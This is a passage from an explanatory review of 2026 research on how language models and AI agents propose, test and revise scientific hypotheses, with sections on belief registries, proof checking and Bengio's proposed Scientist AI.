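These percentages are shares of traces, so an agent that used nine results and overlooked a tenth would apparently count towards the 68%. The 26% may understate how often agents revise a hypothesis when evidence contradicts it, because some traces may contain no such evidence. For example, if evidence contradicted the agent's hypothesis in 40 out of 100 traces and the agent revised it in 26 of those, it would have responded correctly 65% of the time.

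Agents ignored evidence most often in the procedural tasks (82% of traces) and least often in those that required inference (60%). A routine procedure produces many results that don't bear on any hypothesis, so ignoring some of the evidence is probably harmless. Traces from human scientists doing the same tasks would show how much of this behavior is unusual.

The agents were nonetheless unreliable at inference. When they repeated a task that involved identifying ions or molecules, the chance that every attempt succeeded fell below 5% within four to six attempts. The researchers also started agents partway through an earlier successful attempt. Giving agents one or two steps from that attempt improved results on procedural tasks, but on chemical inference tasks it helped only when the steps covered nearly the whole solution.

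This study did not measure simplicity or textual frequency, but an agent that ignores its evidence keeps its prior, so whatever made it favour its first hypothesis will also determine its conclusion. Reasoning models updated their beliefs almost exactly as they should have in ProteinWorld, but there the prompt gave the probability of each result, whereas these agents had to recognise for themselves that a result mattered. All three models are also more than a year old.

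### Narrower choices than the literature

Carlon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Like a Scientist?*, studied what language models suggest before any evidence comes in. They asked GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 how to investigate the research questions from 1,000 recent computer-science papers, then compared the AI models proposed in the answers with those in the papers. The proposed models were about as varied as an even spread over 59 to 96 models, compared with 1,232 for the papers' choices.

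The share of academic and other lesser-known models that appeared only once was 23 to 24 percentage points lower in the suggestions than in the papers. Academic models that appeared more than once were slightly overrepresented, so the suggestions underrepresented rare models, not academic models in general. The three language models also tended to agree with each other more than with the papers.

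Part of the gap may be unavoidable, because many computer-science papers introduce their own model, which nobody else could have suggested. Suggesting a well-known model can also be good advice, since using one makes results easier to compare.

A language model that matched frequencies would suggest rare options about as often as papers use them. These language models suggested them less often, possibly because they give the most likely answer each time. Suppose 30 of 100 papers use the same famous model and the other 70 each use a different one. The famous model is the best single guess for every paper, so a language model that always gave the most likely answer would suggest only that one, even though the papers use 71.

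*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) reports results that can't be explained by models always choosing the likeliest option. The researchers took 11,683 published papers and identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired each one. Nine models read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and proposed new ideas. GPT-5.4-mini then sorted the human and AI ideas into seven types of motivation, such as explaining a contradiction or filling a gap in the evidence.

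The need to connect separate lines of work motivated 12.1% of the human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. With seven types of motivation, the most common must account for at least a seventh (14.3%) of the human ideas, so a model that always chose the most common human motivation would not choose this one. A preference for simplicity doesn't explain the result either, since an idea that joins two methods has more parts than one that improves a single method.

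The prompt probably contributed to the difference. An instruction to find gaps across a handful of papers encourages ideas that connect them. The human authors had read far more and had no such instruction. Giving researchers the same abstracts and instruction would show how much of the difference remains.

### Simple hypotheses that people seldom write

Null hypotheses separate simplicity from frequency more clearly. An example is the prediction that speaking two languages has no effect on the ability to plan and control attention, after adjusting for social background. This is simpler than predicting an effect because it involves one fewer cause and fixes the effect's size at zero instead of leaving it as a free parameter. But journals rarely publish studies that find no effect, and researchers often don't submit them.

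Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, extracted the puzzle addressed by each of 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine. They gave the puzzles to 26 language models, which proposed as many hypotheses for each puzzle as the preprint's authors had. The scientists predicted the absence of an expected effect (a null hypothesis) in 0.8% of papers, and every model did so much less often. In a separate sample of journal articles from 2026, the human figure was about 1.0% and no model exceeded 0.35%. In 90.6% of the cases where the scientists had proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did.

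So the models favoured the kind of hypothesis people write more often over the kind with fewer parameters. They also proposed null hypotheses less often than the authors did, so again they were doing more than matching frequencies.

Rates this low are hard to measure. The researchers detected null hypotheses with a classifier that was 99.5% accurate in testing, so its errors could be about as common as the null hypotheses themselves. But errors that affected both groups equally wouldn't create the gap. The authors may have had a reason to expect no effect that the models lacked, such as preliminary results. Also, "there is no effect" is seldom a good answer to a question about why something happens.

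It is also uncertain why models avoid null hypotheses. If they learned to in post-training, models without post-training should propose more of them. The post-trained versions proposed 71% and 91% fewer in two of three comparisons, but 3% more in the third.

The models avoided null hypotheses, but the reasoning models' hypotheses were still as varied as the authors' own. The other models' hypotheses clustered together.

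Scientists may narrow the range further when they choose which suggestions to follow. In a survey, 6,749 of the preprints' authors rated AI hypotheses about their own work. They were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, and a hypothesis's probability influenced them more than its novelty did. Language models that rated the same hypotheses agreed only weakly with the scientists and placed almost all of them in the upper middle of the scale.

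### Asking for new theories

An obvious remedy is to ask the model for something new. In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 for either accurate or novel theories about AI research, written either from memory or with up to 100 relevant papers. They then searched for papers from the following six months that tested the theories' predictions.

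| | From memory | With papers |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for accuracy: evidence that supported the predictions | 88% | 90% |
| Asked for novelty: evidence that supported the predictions | 34% | 61% |
| Asked for accuracy: laws that later papers tested | 45% | 51% |
| Asked for novelty: laws that later papers tested | 4% | 16% |

When GPT-4.1 worked from memory, its novel predictions were usually wrong. Reading the literature nearly doubled their success rate, so the problem was partly a lack of information rather than novelty itself. The model seems to have been overconfident. It gave the novel laws it proposed from memory an average probability of 67%, only 12 points below the 79% it gave to the accurate ones.

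The 34% is a rough figure because later papers tested only 34 of those laws. All the success rates may be too high, because researchers publish positive results more readily. A language model also did the searching and scoring.

### Facts that appear only once

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) theorize that how much a model can discover depends on monofacts, their term for facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

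The theory starts from the Good–Turing estimate, which estimates how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, 50 of which are the only one of their species on the list. The next bird then has about a 5% chance of belonging to a new species. Similarly, if 20% of training documents state a fact found in no other document, about 20% of further documents would state a fact absent from the training data. A well-calibrated model should therefore give about 20% of its probability to unseen statements.

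Kalai and Vempala showed in 2024 that almost all of this probability must go to falsehoods if every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, because there are vastly more false statements than true ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues replace that assumption. They suppose that a limited set of unseen statements, called the frontier, is more plausible than the rest, and that each statement on it has a probability between α and β of being true. With a large amount of training text, their two main results are approximately:

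α(1 − ρ)(μ − e) ≤ D ≤ β(μ + e)

D is the expected total probability that the model assigns to its potential discoveries, which are the true statements on the frontier. μ is the share of training documents that state monofacts, and e is the model's calibration error. ρ is the share of the model's probability for unseen statements that goes to wild guesses outside the frontier.

If μ is 20%, e is 2%, α is 10%, β is 50% and ρ is 40%, then D is between about 1% and 11%. The model can't make these discoveries without also making mistakes. If each statement on the frontier has a 10% chance of being true, the model will produce an average of nine falsehoods for each discovery.

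The theory also assumes that each document states a single fact and that the training text contains no false statements. Real training text meets neither condition, as the popular account of lift shows. The second assumption matters more here because it rules out popular theories that are wrong, so the theory covers discoveries that add to what people have written but not ones that correct it.

To test the theory, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models on entries from a materials database, varying the share of examples whose combination of chemical elements appeared only once. The models were then given descriptions of the structure and properties of materials added to the database later, and had to work out their formulas. The models found more of the formulas when more of the training combinations had appeared only once. A similar test with DNA sequences gave the same result.

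Greater variety in the training examples might have explained this, so the researchers also compared training sets that each had 10,000 examples of the same 5,000 combinations. At one extreme, every combination appeared twice. At the other, 4,000 appeared once and the remaining 1,000 appeared six times each. The model still made more discoveries when more combinations appeared only once.

When the researchers trained the models on the same examples three or five times in the second stage, having more combinations that appeared only once no longer led to more discoveries. The extra passes helped when few combinations had appeared only once, but a single pass was best when most had. The researchers attribute this to the models' worsening calibration. The result suggests that repeating facts during training can make a model worse at discovering new ones.

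### When a computer can check the answer

The limit on D applies to a single attempt. If 1% of a system's attempts succeed and the attempts are independent, 500 attempts have a 99.3% chance of including at least one success. This is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. In mathematics, a program such as Lean can identify a successful attempt by checking every step of the proof.

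One proof found by AI went against an answer that was both simple and popular. The usual way to multiply two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) takes about n³ steps, and mathematicians wanted to know the smallest possible exponent. It can't be below 2, because the product contains n² numbers. Decades of work had lowered the best known exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. That value also has a shorter description than a fraction, and it would mean that multiplying large matrices takes hardly more work than writing down the result.

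Andreas Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes OpenAI's claim that its system determined the exponent to be exactly 9/4. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying matrices with 10,000 rows and columns would take about a billion steps with an exponent of 9/4, compared with 100 million with an exponent of 2.

The proof came in two parts. In October 2026, OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, which was still consistent with the expectation that further work would lower it to 2. The November paper contradicted the popular answer of 2 by proving that no method can improve on 9/4, and it gave the exponent in a form that Lean can check.

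We can't tell from this whether the system started out expecting 2. But if it did, a checked proof would have overridden even a strong prior. Suppose the odds were 1,000 to one in favour of 2, and a checked proof of 9/4 is a million times more probable if 9/4 is correct than if 2 is. The odds would then be 1,000 to one in favour of 9/4.

Uzunoglu and colleagues mention another case from 2026, in which an AI model helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture since 1939. The conjecture is that if a certain quantity calculated from a set of polynomials is a nonzero constant, other polynomials can always undo what the first set does. Anyone can check a counterexample, whatever they believed about the conjecture beforehand, by calculating that quantity and showing that two different inputs give the same output.

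Checking can let a system move beyond the common answer, because unlikely ideas take little effort to try and only one has to succeed. But the system still has to produce the right idea. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the strongest models readily rejected a familiar law when shown the correct alternative, but never found an altered historical law on their own from four observations.

### Sciences without a proof checker

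An experiment rarely settles a question as firmly as a proof. Suppose a popular theory starts out ahead of its rival by 1,000 to one, and each independent experiment favours the rival by five to one. The popular theory is still ahead by 1.6 to one after four experiments, and the rival takes the lead only after the fifth. A laboratory would have to pay for all five experiments, even though it would believe the rival was probably wrong until it saw the last result. An agent that always tested the most likely hypothesis might never run them.

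The lesson from mathematics is therefore to let agents pursue unlikely ideas mainly where tests are easy to run and don't depend on the agent's own opinion. Simulations and automated laboratories can provide such tests for some questions. Jansen and colleagues' method of comparing theories with later papers is another option, but it takes months and can only assess theories that other people happen to test.

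Having another language model judge the ideas is a poor substitute. Given only the puzzle and the hypotheses, DeepSeek-R1 rated the AI hypotheses 7.3 out of 9 for novelty on average and the authors' own hypotheses 6.2, Bao and colleagues report. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated them 6.7 and 4.4. The judges may share the preferences of the models whose work they assess.

### Keeping a record of hypotheses and beliefs

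Researchers can also make an agent write down its hypotheses and its confidence in each. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a registry for this. The agent gives each new hypothesis a probability, which it can change only by attaching evidence that passes a check. It can declare a hypothesis supported at 80% or above and refuted at 20% or below.

In tests of the registry, GPT-5.5 worked on questions about why a simulation of atomic forces favours certain crystal structures. In one case, the agent assigned a 50% probability to an explanation that sounded plausible from textbooks, then lowered it to 14% after testing the explanation. It proposed a refined version at 58% and lowered that to 18%. So the agent didn't always keep a textbook idea when results contradicted it.

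However, every hypothesis that started with a probability above 70% was eventually supported. The researchers note that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or may not have tested those hypotheses rigorously enough. Asking a second agent to try to refute them would help distinguish between these explanations.

The registry also does little to encourage simplicity. The agent gave merged hypotheses an average starting probability of 81%, compared with 35% for entirely new ones. A merged hypothesis that includes everything in the original hypotheses can't be more probable than any of them. The averages don't prove that the agent broke this rule, because it had gathered more evidence by the time it merged hypotheses. But its final theories were complicated. One, which the agent gave a probability of 96%, had a main rule about electric charge, refinements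 for the size and bonding of atoms, and exceptions for particular elements.

An agent without the registry spent 83% of its recorded steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The comparison included only three runs of each agent, and an agent with a tool for recording beliefs would be expected to record more of them. The comparison doesn't show that the registry led to better conclusions.

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces EpiCompass, a system that keeps a tree of hypotheses with the evidence for and against each one. It proposes four candidates at a time and reviews the whole tree before giving an answer. On NewtonBench, the benchmark of altered physical laws, EpiCompass raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 46.6% to 60.9%. Proposing four candidates without the tree raised it only to 49.9%.

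The agent kept a hypothesis despite recognising contrary evidence in 15.7% of attempts without EpiCompass and in 9.5% with it. The share of attempts in which the agent explored too few ideas fell only from 16.9% to 14.8%, a difference of about five attempts out of 243. EpiCompass seems to have helped the agent give up bad hypotheses more than it helped the agent think of new ones.

This improvement doesn't necessarily contradict Ríos-García and colleagues, who found that the software around a model explained only 1.5% of the variation in success that their analysis could account for. They compared two systems that differed mainly in how the agent expressed its actions. Neither was designed to track beliefs, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit from tracking them.

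Better predictions don't always come with better explanations. In DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark of simulated worlds with strange physics, EpiCompass cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's prediction error by a factor of ten, but the score for its written explanations fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51.

### Treating text as claims to be explained

A record of beliefs doesn't correct a bad prior that comes from the training text. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a different kind of system, called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that could explain the observations, with a prior that favours simpler ones. Another part would use those theories to answer questions and state how uncertain the answers are. The system would not pursue goals of its own.

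Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its training text as something a person wrote, which may or may not be true. If most passages on lift say that air moves faster over the top of a wing because its path is longer, an ordinary model learns to repeat that explanation. Scientist AI would instead consider possible reasons why so many people wrote it, such as that it's true or that a mistake spread from one textbook to the next.

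Suppose the popular explanation would become this popular 90% of the time if true, and 45% of the time if false but easy to remember. Its popularity then favours it by only two to one, however many copies there are. If the two explanations were equally probable beforehand, and a film of the airflow favours the better one by 100 to one, the odds are now 50 to one against the popular one.

In this design, the system would treat how often a claim is written as evidence, and its prior would favour simpler explanations. The prior could still mislead, since it would presumably favour an exponent of 2 over 9/4, but a proof would override it. Working out why people write what they do is a harder problem. If the system's theory of this could attribute any statement to error or imitation, the system could dismiss true claims as easily as false ones.

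Bengio and colleagues present a design and a research plan for Scientist AI, without results from a trained system. Shao and colleagues' experiments with copied reports provide the closest evidence. Even the strongest models did much worse when the prompt described the dependence between reports in words instead of figures. Scientist AI would have to estimate that dependence itself, for every claim in its training text.
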